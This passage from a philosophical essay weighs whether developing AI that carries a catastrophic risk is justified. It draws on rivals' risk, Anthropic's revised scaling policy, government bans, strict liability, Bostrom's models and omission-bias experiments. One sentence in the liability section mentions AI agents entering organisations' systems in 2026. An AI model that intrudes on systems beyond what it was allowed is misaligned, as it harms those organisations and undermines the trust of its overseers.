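| Both | 11.65% |

You would then be the safer developer but would still have made the world more dangerous. You might make up for it by influencing the rival, for instance by showing it better safety methods. To bring the combined risk back to 7%, you would have to cut the rival's own risk from 7% to about 2.1%.

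Anthropic makes a version of this argument. It had committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", a remark quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026). When it announced the change, Anthropic said it had once hoped governments would help bring in safeguards that one company could hardly achieve alone.

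The policy distinguishes between the absolute risk posed by Anthropic's models and their marginal risk, which accounts for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". In the example, your absolute risk is 5%. Your marginal risk is −2 percentage points if you replace the rival and +4.65 if you don't. A deontologist who objects to endangering people will care most about the absolute risk, and a consequentialist will care most about the marginal risk.

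Anthropic promises to say when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from everyone else's. If the marginal argument, that its models add little risk, plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and a separate trust that shares in its oversight must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also says it will delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched, until it can show comparable safety. In those situations it could no longer argue that a less careful developer would otherwise lead. But both commitments to delay depend on clear or strong evidence about competitors, and Anthropic warns that it will often lack enough information to tell.

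Amodei's case for building AI relies on rivals too. In his September essay he wrote that not building it either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", although he also called building it too fast reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that Anthropic could make the overall risk lower than if the company didn't exist, because other companies could adopt its published safety methods, and competition for staff and customers would push them to match its practices. He insisted that this did not mean rushing to build safe AI before others built unsafe AI. So he is mainly counting on influence over rivals, which in the example would have to bring their risk down to about 2.1%. He said a company has more influence when it leads, but conceded that its lead also accelerates the field. He still considered a pause neither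 feasible nor desirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

Critics have questioned both the facts and the people judging them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation changes what companies find profitable. He also points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it an interest in believing that the race cannot be stopped. It also matters whether a company helped to create the race it cites. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks how far Anthropic broke its promises when it abandoned its earlier commitments.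 People may have joined or supported Anthropic because it had promised to stop, whereas Jim had made no promise to refuse the captain's offer.

On internet forums, AI researchers and their critics have had much the same argument about whether anyone should work at a leading AI company. One critic said that if several people are planning to murder Bob, you still may not murder him yourself by a method slightly less likely to succeed. A defender compared developers to a surgeon, as Bostrom does, and the critic replied that surgeons need consent. The murder analogy assumes that your attempt adds to the others, which is why it doesn't help Bob. If your attempt somehow stopped all the others, the case would be much more like Jim's.

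The defender also did not want countries to give up their nuclear weapons while their rivals kept theirs. The critic warned that a general who assumes war is inevitable will never take responsibility for starting one. They also disagreed about what would happen if Anthropic stopped. The defender thought the other companies would carry on. The critic expected that a company closing a multi-billion-dollar business for fear of human extinction would alarm the public and its competitors' employees. Another participant guessed that if the three leading companies all stopped, advanced AI would arrive five to ten years later. One person who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable believed the work reduced the danger overall, but gave about a 25% chance that it was a terrible mistake.

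None of these people knows how likely a rival is to build, or whether one company's work replaces its rivals' or adds to it. The argument depends on both, and the people estimating them are usually those who gain most from building. That is a good reason to demand more evidence than a developer's claim to be safer, but it doesn't refute the argument. If a rival were certain to build at a 7% risk and you could stop it by building at a 5% risk, refusing would leave everybody in more danger.

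### Governments and the power to forbid

The law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argue that governments can't defend themselves by saying they merely allowed a harm. Their example in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (2005) was the death penalty. Some studies at the time suggested that it deterred murder, and one estimated that each execution prevented about eighteen murders. If such estimates were right, Sunstein and Vermeule argued, governments might be obliged to execute murderers, because more innocent people would die if they refused. The obvious objection is that a government kills the people it executes, but only fails to prevent the murders that executions would have deterred.

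One argument is that the distinction between doing and allowing harm doesn't work for governments, even if it works for individuals. A private person can mind their own business, but a government is always choosing among policies for what other people may do. It decides what to forbid, what to permit and how strictly to enforce its rules, and leaving something unregulated is also a policy. On this view, a government that could have prevented a death can't claim that it did nothing.

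For AI, this would mean that governments should compare total expected deaths with and without it. In the running example, they should permit AI because it reduces expected deaths from 800 million to 552 million, even if it would be wrong for a company to build it. If the risk from AI were 9%, above the neutral rule's limit of about 8.2%, they should ban it, and a government that left developers alone would be as responsible for the additional deaths as if it had caused them.

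Part of the reply to Sunstein and Vermeule was about evidence. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that existing studies could not show whether the death penalty raised murder rates, lowered them or had no effect. That conclusion does not address their moral argument, which Carol Steiker, another law professor, answered in the same volume of the *Stanford Law Review* as their article. She argued that a state that deliberately kills someone commits a different kind of wrong from one that fails to prevent a murder, and that their reasoning could justify punishments almost everyone rejects, provided they deterred enough crime.

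It is also unclear why it should matter that governments always have to choose. Individuals always choose among options too, and one option can still be killing someone while another is letting someone die. Sunstein and Vermeule have a stronger argument when they say that governments have a special duty to protect people. But a lifeguard also has a special duty to save swimmers, and it would still be worse for him to drown one than to let one drown. American constitutional law also draws this distinction. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that officials who had failed to protect a boy from his violent father had not violated his constitutional rights.

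Woollard's argument about ownership suggests a position in between. She argues that people may sometimes allow harm because their bodies belong to them. A government has no body or private life to protect, so it has less excuse than a person for allowing harm, although it can't owe unlimited help because it spends other people's money and labour. But its citizens need protection from harm by the government just as much as from harm by each other. On this view, Sunstein and Vermeule are right that governments must answer for what they allow, but it doesn't follow that governments may do whatever saves the most lives.

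A ban on AI is harder to classify. In November 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. In the running example, an effective ban would leave people facing 800 million expected deaths instead of 552 million. The government didn't create the background dangers, so one could say it merely allows these deaths. But a ban also resembles holding back a bystander who is about to throw a rope to a drowning man. If you do that, you interfere with somebody else's rescue, and many people would say you killed the man.

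The comparison with the rope leaves out the risk to others. Suppose a police officer stops the driver in Foot's Rescue case from running his jeep over the woman on the path. The five people on the beach drown, but the officer hasn't killed them. He has stopped the driver from saving them by a means the driver had no right to use. Whether a ban on AI is like holding back the bystander or like stopping the jeep therefore depends on whether developers may impose the risk. Developers who say that a ban would kill people by depriving them of cures assume that they had the right to build AI.

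Drug regulation is a useful comparison because it also blocks aid. In the United States, a patients' group called the Abigail Alliance argued in court that terminally ill people had a constitutional right to try drugs not yet approved by regulators. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2007. Many people find that decision harsh, since the main risk would have fallen on patients who had chosen to accept it. A ban on dangerous AI would be easier to defend, because the risk falls on everyone, including people who want nothing to do with the technology.

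This defence covers only systems that endanger third parties. A ban that also stopped a narrow system for reading medical scans would be much more like holding back the bystander. A delay falls in between, since it blocks aid for a time but may make the eventual system safer. Amodei's November proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successors.

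Governments also have rivals. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei as saying that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. A government that bans AI at 5% while another country goes on to build it at 7% is in much the same position as Jim. But governments can negotiate with each other and check whether others are keeping an agreement, so it is harder for them than for a company to claim they had to take a rival's plans as given.

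### Rescue and dangerous activities in law

English and American law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania rejected a widow's claim against a man who, she said, had urged her husband to jump into a trench full of water and then let him drown. Several European countries punish people who fail to help someone in danger. The maximum sentence is five years in prison in France and one year in Germany. But both countries punish murder far more severely, and neither makes it a crime for a company to decline to develop a cure.

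People who have created a danger are in a different position. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises American case law in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. Under its rules, someone whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or limit that harm, even if the conduct wasn't wrongful. This resembles the duty of the woman with the poisoned teapot, and it would give a company a legal reason to recall a dangerous system it had released in good faith.

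People who cause an accident normally have to pay only if they were at fault. But anyone who carries out an abnormally dangerous activity, such as blasting with explosives, is strictly liable, which means they must pay for the physical harm that results however careful they were. The rule goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case decided by the House of Lords in 1868, in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Under the current *Restatement*, an activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. An earlier edition also listed the activity's value to the community as a factor for courts to consider, but the current one leaves this out.

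Strict liability lets people impose a risk as long as they pay for the harm. *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a Minnesota case about a different rule, illustrates the moral idea. During a violent storm, a crew kept their ship tied to a dock, which the ship damaged. The court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay for the damage. AI developers might likewise be justified in building AI because it lowers the total risk, but still owe something to the people it harms. This view would give moral weight to the difference between doing and allowing without treating it as a reason to forbid AI.

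*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. Weil's argument is mainly about incentives. In negligence cases, courts tend to ask whether a developer took the usual precautions, and it may be impossible to prove that some better precaution would have prevented the harm. A developer that is liable even if it took the usual precautions has a reason to look for new ones, and to delay a release if it finds none. One objection is that AI is already in common use, so the proposal would have to separate the few companies that train the most powerful systems from the many people who use ordinary ones. Courts would also have to decide whether the risk is "highly significant", a question on which published estimates disagree.

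Few legislatures have gone that far. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required reasonable care. A 2025 Rhode Island bill came closer to Weil's proposal by making developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using their systems. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. But claimants still have to show a defect, which they wouldn't if AI development counted as abnormally dangerous. A federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over a chatbot to go ahead in 2025, but that ruling didn't treat AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity like blasting either. None of the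 five principles for legislation that Amodei set out in November 2026 is about liability.

Liability works poorly for catastrophes because nobody may be left to sue or to pay. Even at a low value of $1 million per life, the 400 million expected deaths in the running example come to $400 trillion, more than three times the world's annual output. Weil proposes charging developers earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. If there are a hundred lesser failures for every disaster of the same kind that causes $1 trillion of damage nobody could pay for, adding $10 billion to the damages for each lesser failure would make developers pay for the whole risk. This works only if the smaller failures come first and cause harm that courts will compensate. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities covers physical harm, so the organisations whose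 systems AI agents entered in 2026 might have no claim under it.

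## The consequentialist answer: only outcomes count

Consequentialists do not have to decide whether a company that switches off a protective system does harm or allows it, because they think the answer makes no moral difference. Their first premise is that someone killed at forty by a misaligned AI system loses the same decades of life as someone who dies at forty in a nuclear war. The second is consequentialism itself, which implies that the cause of a death can matter only if it makes the outcome worse. The third is that when the outcome is uncertain, each possibility counts in proportion to its probability. If these premises are true, a death that developers cause counts exactly as much as one they fail to prevent, so the weight on harm done (*w*) is 1 and the neutral rule is correct. In the running example, building AI is then right, because 552 million expected deaths are better than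 800 million.

Most deontologists agree that the two deaths are equally bad, and that in Foot's Rescue case five deaths are a worse outcome than one. But they deny that this settles whether the driver may run over the woman on the path.

Some consequentialists try to accommodate part of their view. Following the economist Amartya Sen, they count violations of rights among the bad things in an outcome, so a killing is worse than an accidental death. This gives extra weight to deaths from AI, but equally to deaths from nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which are also killings and make up most of the background risk. It also implies that everybody has a reason to minimise the number of killings, whoever commits them, so the driver could still run over the woman if that would prevent five murders.

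The view is also demanding in the other direction. If *w* is 1, a company in the running example that could build AI but declines to does something as bad as causing 248 million expected deaths. That sounds absurd, and consequentialists usually reply by separating wrongness from blame, since blaming people is an act with its own consequences. Blaming companies that release dangerous systems may deter others, while blaming everyone who has failed to invent a cure would achieve very little. A consequentialist can therefore condemn reckless developers more harshly than idle ones without giving extra weight to the deaths they cause.

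### Counting the years of people now alive

Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence is the fullest recent application of this approach. He compares how long people can expect to live with and without superintelligence. He does not argue that *w* is 1, but he counts a year of life lost to AI the same as a year lost to cancer.

In his simplest model, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it succeeds, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07% a year, and at a constant 0.07% people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

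(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true of any *x* below about 97%.

This is the neutral rule with years of life in place of chances of survival. The limit in the running example, (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), equals 1 − (1 − *b*)/(1 − *c*), which is 1 minus the ratio of the chance of surviving without AI to the chance of surviving once AI has succeeded. With the example's numbers, that is 1 − 0.90/0.98, or 8.2%. Bostrom's version is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. His limit is much higher because he includes ordinary ageing and assumes that AI would almost abolish it.

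The 97% therefore depends mostly on the benefit he assumes. Bostrom also considers success adding only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to treat. The limit is then 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If success added ten years, the gap the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected between slow and rapid AI progress by 2100, the limit would be 20%.

The limit also depends on whether a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. Bostrom's later models include a discount rate, with a middle value of 3% a year. At that rate, 40 expected years are worth about 18 undiscounted ones, and 1,400 are worth only about 33, because years after the first century count for almost nothing. For the choice between launching now and never launching, this lowers the limit from 97% to about 44%. Many philosophers think it irrational to care less about a year of life merely because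 it comes later, and they would keep the 97% limit, but anyone who discounts this way cannot use it.

If waiting makes AI safer, Bostrom's best launch date balances the risk that safety research removes against the deaths that occur in the meantime. In most of his cases, the best delay is a few years at most. If the risk falls by a tenth each year and there is no discounting, his formula gives no delay for a starting risk of 5% and a delay of about nine years for a starting risk of 50%.

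Bostrom considers only people who already exist and leaves the interests of future generations to later work. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, because nobody controls the launch date and an attempt to delay could go wrong. For example, a pause might push development into secret military programmes, or come too early and discredit a later one. His practical summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning moving quickly towards the capability and being ready to pause before using it fully. He notes that old and ill people have more to gain from an early launch than young and healthy ones.

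Critics have objected that the model counts only years of life for people alive today, many of whom also want humanity to continue after they are gone. A consequentialist can accept this and add those wishes to the sum. The mathematician Olle Häggström raises an objection from outside the consequentialist framework, that humanity, unlike a surgical patient, has not consented to AI.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

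Bostrom gave very different advice in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which counts everyone who might ever live. If humanity eventually settles other star systems, the number of future people could be enormous, and each year of delay means that a huge number of people never live. On this view, avoiding extinction still matters more than speed, because the galaxies will last for billions of years. Even a long delay would lose only a small fraction of the total value, whereas extinction would lose all of it. If that value would otherwise build up evenly over a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

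Even someone who counts future people should wait only if waiting lowers the total risk, and background dangers continue in the meantime. Suppose the probabilities in the running example cover a century and every catastrophe is an extinction. Ten more years without AI would then add about 0.8 percentage points of background risk. On the view in the 2003 paper, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if safety research cut AI risk from 5% to below about 4.2%.

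If only existing people count, the same delay does far more harm. About 620 million people would die of ordinary causes during those ten years, and if AI could have given them centuries of life, reducing the risk by one percentage point would not come close to making up for the years they lost.

Neither paper gives extra weight to the deaths that developers cause, so *w* is 1 in both. They differ on whose interests count. Two deontologists could disagree about that too, and resolving their disagreement would not settle whether killing is worse than letting die.

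### Is the asymmetry a bias?

Consequentialists still have to explain why so many people think it matters who causes a death. One explanation is that these people are making a mistake that psychologists call omission bias, a tendency to prefer harmful omissions to equally or less harmful acts. The best-known evidence comes from *Reluctance to vaccinate*, in which Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people about imaginary vaccines.

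In their first experiment, 53 undergraduates read about a disease that kills 10 out of every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease completely but has side effects that kill some children, not necessarily the ones who would have died without it. The students chose the highest vaccine death rate a government should tolerate in a compulsory programme. Someone who only wanted to save as many children as possible would accept 9 deaths from the vaccine to prevent 10 from the disease. Only 9% of the students gave an answer that high, 57% chose something between 1 and 8, and 23% said the government should tolerate no deaths.

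These answers imply a value for *w*. If somebody will accept at most *v* deaths from the vaccine in exchange for preventing 10 from the disease, then *w* × *v* = 10, so *w* = 10/*v*. A student who accepts 5 deaths gives each death from the vaccine twice the weight of a death from the disease. No finite weight is high enough to explain the answer of a student who accepts none.

In a second experiment, Ritov and Baron varied the story and asked 28 students whether they would vaccinate their own child at each death rate from 0 to 10 in 10,000 among vaccinated children. Unvaccinated children always had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying. Ritov and Baron excluded four students who seemed to have misunderstood the task.

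| What the students read about the vaccine | Average highest death rate they accepted, per 10,000 | Implied *w* |
|---|---|---|
| It has fatal side effects | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Only 100 in 10,000 children are vulnerable to the side effects, and no test can identify them | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| As above, and a chemical in the body explains which children are vulnerable | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| It has no side effects but sometimes fails to prevent the disease | 7.1 | 1.4 |

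The answers were much the same when the question was whether to support a law requiring vaccination. The later article *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reported that students who were reluctant to vaccinate accepted, on average, a vaccine risk about half that of the disease, which makes *w* about 2 for them.

A weight of 1.8 would change the verdict in the running example, because the 400 million expected deaths from AI would count as 720 million, more than the 648 million that building AI would prevent. But the last row of the table is a reason not to attribute all of the 1.8 to the difference between doing and allowing. A vaccine that sometimes fails kills nobody, so the parent only fails to prevent the deaths in that row. The students still accepted only 7.1 deaths on average, although 9 would have been an improvement. Dividing 7.1 by the 5.5 deaths they accepted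 from a vaccine that itself kills leaves a weight of only about 1.3 for causing the death. At that weight, the deaths from AI would count as 520 million, and building it would still be right.

The two middle rows are harder for a defender of the asymmetry to accept. Students became noticeably more reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that some unidentifiable children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine, even though this didn't change the chance of death. Equivalent information about the disease had no clear effect. If people react to AI in the same way, unknowns inside an AI system will worry them more than equally serious unknowns about pandemics or war.

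In the same study, 40 other students wrote down how many deaths from the disease would persuade them to vaccinate. Their average answer was 2,584 when the vaccine killed 10 children in 100,000, and 10,693 when it killed 1,000. The implied *w* is 258 in the first case and about 11 in the second, which suggests that these students were not applying a fixed weight. A few very large answers could also have raised the averages a great deal, because the students could write any number.

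### What later studies found

Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, argued that problems with earlier measures had made people look more opposed to vaccination than they were. They asked 103 undergraduates and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate if the vaccine and the disease were equally risky. Anyone whose *w* was even slightly above 1 should refuse, yet a clear majority in both groups accepted the vaccine. In their data, people's choices depended on how much they expected to regret a bad result, which for some was a reason to vaccinate. Few people mentioned acting or not acting when they explained their choice. Baron and Ritov replied in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* with a review of the dispute and new data.

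Better evidence supports a difference in how people judge others. In a 1991 study by Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Baron, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. In one version he recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing when his opponent orders it. Ten of 33 people thought recommending it was worse than staying silent, and none thought the reverse. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful replication of one experiment from that study. Jamison and colleagues ran the replication in 2020 with 313 participants and a preregistered plan.

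*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) combines 49 results from 13 articles. On average, people judged harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions by a moderate 0.45 standard deviations (plausibly between 0.14 and 0.77). There were some signs that journals had been more willing to publish positive results. The effect was larger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions about what to do. This is roughly what a consequentialist would hope for, since people can blame killing more than letting die and still choose the option with fewer deaths.

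In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (1994), Asch, Baron and colleagues surveyed readers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. According to Baron and Ritov, mothers who showed omission bias were also more likely to resist vaccinating their own children. But these readers were unusually interested in the subject, and parents who already distrusted the vaccine may have answered the hypothetical questions to match.

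The most useful evidence for the consequentialist may come from how people choose between risks to their own lives. Morality may forbid me to kill a stranger to save five others, but I wrong nobody by choosing the smaller of two risks to myself. Scientific American described an online study in which 2,400 participants imagined a flu with a 10% chance of killing and a vaccine with a 5% chance. Those who imagined deciding for their own child, a patient or a whole hospital system chose the vaccine more often than those deciding for themselves. If people were reluctant to choose the vaccine because they respected other people's rights, one would expect the opposite. Some of the reluctance in these experiments therefore seems to come from something other than a belief that killing is worse than letting die.

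### Why experiments cannot settle the question

Even if every study had found the same thing, calling the result a bias would require a further argument. An experimenter can show that people misjudged the length of two lines by measuring the lines, but no measurement can show whether a death from a vaccine is worse than a death from a disease. The students who accepted 5 deaths to prevent 10 knew the numbers, so they made a mistake only if causing a death should count the same as failing to prevent one.

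Baron and Ritov accept that they cannot prove a bias by showing that people break rules they endorse, because people may stand by the distinction after thinking about it. They call the distinction a bias because it stops people from achieving their goals. By goals they mean outcomes, however, and someone whose goals include not killing anyone achieves that goal by refusing to vaccinate. Ritov and Baron complain that defenders of the asymmetry beg the question by appealing to intuitions about cases, but a definition of bias that assumes only outcomes matter also begs the question.

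Ritov and Baron also offer an argument that does not depend on their experiments. Suppose you must either kill five people or let ten die, and chance picks the victims from the same population. Everyone in that population is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so everyone would prefer you to act. They conclude that refusing hurts everyone in the population. They add that a decision-maker who refuses in order to avoid regret is putting their own feelings before other people's lives. This is a serious argument for acting, but it is a moral one about what people would want, and a survey of students could not confirm or refute it.

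Experiments can still weaken an intuition by explaining it. Ritov and Baron point out that harmful acts usually involve worse intentions, more effort and more knowledge than harmful omissions. People might learn a sensible rule from ordinary cases and then apply it where those differences are absent. The differences are largely absent in the running example, since the developers wish nobody harm and can estimate the deaths on both sides. If this explanation is complete, the intuition is weak evidence about AI. But it is hard to know whether it is complete, and consequentialist intuitions have psychological causes too. The findings about hidden risk groups and free-form answers weaken the intuition more, because they show that particular judgements are unstable. They are a good reason to distrust a precise *w* that somebody has based on their own reactions, but they do not show that the correct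 value is 1.

In one "same children" version of the first experiment, the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway, and the share of students who accepted the maximum risk rose from 9% to 47%. Many students evidently cared whether the vaccine killed a child who would otherwise have lived, and were not just squeamish about injections that kill. Deontologists think this kind of difference between victims matters.

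### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a different way to look for bias. They suspected that many objections to raising human intelligence came from an attachment to the way things are. When somebody thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, their test is to ask whether it would also be bad to reduce it. Someone who says yes must believe that the present level is about the best possible, and should be able to explain why. If they can't, they probably prefer the present level just because it is the present one.

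A version of the test for AI would reverse the starting point. Suppose people built AI long ago, and it has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe this century but keeps the risk from other dangers down to 2%. Shutting it down would bring that risk back up to 10%. Someone who would neither build AI in our world nor shut it down in the imagined one seems to favour whichever situation already exists.

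This is a fair challenge to people who object to AI on the grounds that the outcome would be worse. They might answer that the transition itself has disadvantages, or that we understand familiar dangers better than new ones. Bostrom and Ord accept that such replies can succeed, but the people objecting have to supply one.

Someone who believes in the doing/allowing asymmetry can refuse both to build AI in our world and to shut it down in the other world, without any attachment to the status quo. On their view, each change would harm people in a way that leaving things alone would not. Building AI would create a danger, and shutting it down would take away a protection people rely on, which on several accounts also counts as doing harm. The test was designed to expose bias in judgements about how good the consequences would be, but a deontologist can agree that the world with AI is better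 and still refuse to build it.

Psychologists have found that attachment to the status quo can be separated from a preference for not acting. Baron and Ritov describe experiments in which people had to act to keep things as they were, and they tended to let things change. Much of what looks like attachment to the status quo may therefore be a preference for not acting, though Baron and Ritov's own 1994 experiments also found some attachment to the status quo beyond that preference. The reversal test targets that attachment, and most of the disagreement about AI would remain without it.

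### Caution without extra weight

A consequentialist who thinks *w* is 1 can still want developers to be more careful about creating dangers than the neutral rule suggests. The rule depends on accurate probabilities, and developers are likely to underestimate *a*, the chance that their own system causes a catastrophe.

People tend to believe what suits them, even when they are paid to be accurate. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues assigned participants to the role of plaintiff or defendant in the same motorcycle accident case. Everyone read the same documents and predicted what a judge would award, up to $100,000. On average, the plaintiffs predicted higher awards than the defendants. The gap was smaller when people learned their roles only after reading the documents. Developers learn their role long before they see the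 evidence about their systems. In the running example, a developer who estimates the risk at 5% exceeds the 8.2% limit if the true risk is more than about 1.6 times that estimate.

Honest and unbiased developers would face another problem, which Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose five companies could each build AI, and the true risk is 10%, which is too high to justify building it. Each company estimates the risk independently and has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it is acceptable. The chance that at least one of them builds AI is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Whether AI gets built depends on the most optimistic company, which is also the one most likely to have underestimated the risk.

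Bostrom and his colleagues think people in this position should give some weight to what the others believe, or let the group decide. If the five companies built only when at least three of them judged it safe, the chance of a mistake would fall from 67% to about 6%. A company that estimates the risk at 5% while its four competitors estimate 12% might take the average, 10.6%, and stop. The figures assume the companies make independent errors. If they all rely on the same flawed tests, the curse is weaker, but consulting each other also helps less.

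The curse can also make a group too cautious. If any one of five regulators could block a project, the most pessimistic regulator would decide, and the group would block too many projects that would save lives. Building AI is closer to the opposite case, in which the most optimistic actor decides, as long as several companies can build it and nobody can stop them.

A catastrophe is also irreversible, whereas a developer who waits can usually still launch later, and may soon have a better estimate of the risk. Bostrom includes this in a model where a new system's risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. Developers then run tests that the system fails with a probability equal to its risk. Leaving aside any safety work in the meantime, one pass lowers the average risk from 50% to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. A developer who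 will launch only after a pass therefore faces a much smaller *a* than one who launches immediately.

This is a reason to wait only until the expected evidence arrives. Deaths during a delay count too, and Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. He also observes that tests are worth little unless the people in charge are willing to change their plans when a system fails.

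The last problem is that developers receive much of the gain and bear little of the loss. Bostrom mentions in passing that people who take part in a successful launch might gain an unusual share of the profit and glory. They would die in a catastrophe like everybody else, which gives them some reason to be careful. But each of them has only one life to lose, and the company does not count the other eight billion or so lives among its losses. If skipping six months of tests would add half a percentage point to the risk and secure the market, the company may well skip them. An outsider should expect the *a* of a company under this pressure to be higher than it needs to be, even if the company reports it honestly.

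A consequentialist could respond to all this with a precaution, such as doubling every developer's own risk estimate. The 5% in the running example would become 10%, and the neutral rule would forbid building. A deontologist who sets *w* at 2 would reach the same conclusion, because 400 million expected deaths would count as 800 million, more than the 648 million that building would prevent.

The consequentialist and the deontologist would disagree once the evidence improved. If independent inspectors established that the risk really was 5%, the consequentialist would have no reason left to double it and would tell the developers to go ahead. The deontologist would still think 5% too much, because their objection never depended on doubting the estimate. The consequentialist would also have to be equally suspicious of the other numbers, since a company selling AI may exaggerate how much background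 risk it would remove, and a campaigner against AI may exaggerate *a*. Correcting those errors could weaken or strengthen the case for building, whereas a *w* above 1 can only weaken it.

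## When the harm is only a chance: weights, thresholds and limits

The driver in Foot's Rescue case knows he will kill the woman on the path, and Jim knows he will kill the villager he shoots. The developers in the running example will probably kill nobody. A rule against killing doesn't cover a 5% chance of killing everyone, so deontologists have to extend it.

Risk is hardest to handle for those who think the rule against killing is absolute, meaning that no benefit could justify breaking it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that an absolute rule against any action with some chance of killing would forbid almost everything people do. A rule against only those actions that are certain to kill would forbid very little, since hardly anything is certain in advance, and developers could release a system with a 99% chance of killing everyone if the benefits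 were large enough. A rule that applies once the chance of killing passes some limit causes trouble when people take several risks in a row. Huemer thinks the simplest solution is to drop the claim that the rule is absolute and treat it as a strong reason that large enough benefits can outweigh.

### Putting a weight on the harm

On Huemer's proposal, if the certainty of killing someone gives you a reason of weight *W* against acting, a probability *p* of killing them gives you a reason of weight *p* × *W*. If *w* is again the weight on deaths that developers cause, they may build AI in the running example only if

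*w* × *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* < *b*.

This is the neutral rule with a *w* in front of the first *a*. Rearranging gives the highest risk from AI that developers may impose:

*a* < (*b* − *c*)/(*w* − *c*).

The table keeps the remaining background risk (*c*) at 2%.

| Weight on harm done (*w*) | Highest acceptable risk from AI if background risk is 10% | Background risk needed to justify a 5% risk from AI |
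|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| 1.62 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 16.9% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 26.9% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 51.9% |

At a 5% risk, the verdict changes once *w* exceeds 1.62, because 400 million expected deaths multiplied by 1.62 equals the 648 million deaths that building AI would prevent. That is a low weight for a deontologist. The usual verdict on Rescue requires a *w* above 5, and anyone who uses the same weight for AI can't accept a risk above about 1.6%. But no finite weight rules out all risk. Even with *w* at 1,000, developers could impose a risk of up to 0.008%.

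Deontologists have been wary of calculations like this because the usual argument for them is that they give the best results in the long run. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five has already decided that the best results don't always justify the means. Lazar argues in *Duty and Doubt* that deontologists can reject that argument and still use the calculations. They need only accept that people can compare their reasons with one another, and that a reason loses strength in proportion to the chance that it doesn't apply.

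He defends the first assumption with the example of a bomb that would save a national park but kill an innocent person. If nobody can compare the beauty of the park with the wrongness of the killing, nobody can say whether to set off the bomb. The same would be true if the bomb had only one chance in a million of killing anyone, because anyone who could compare the two at those odds could also compare them if the death were certain. Since almost any choice might involve reasons of this kind, people could hardly assess any choice at all.

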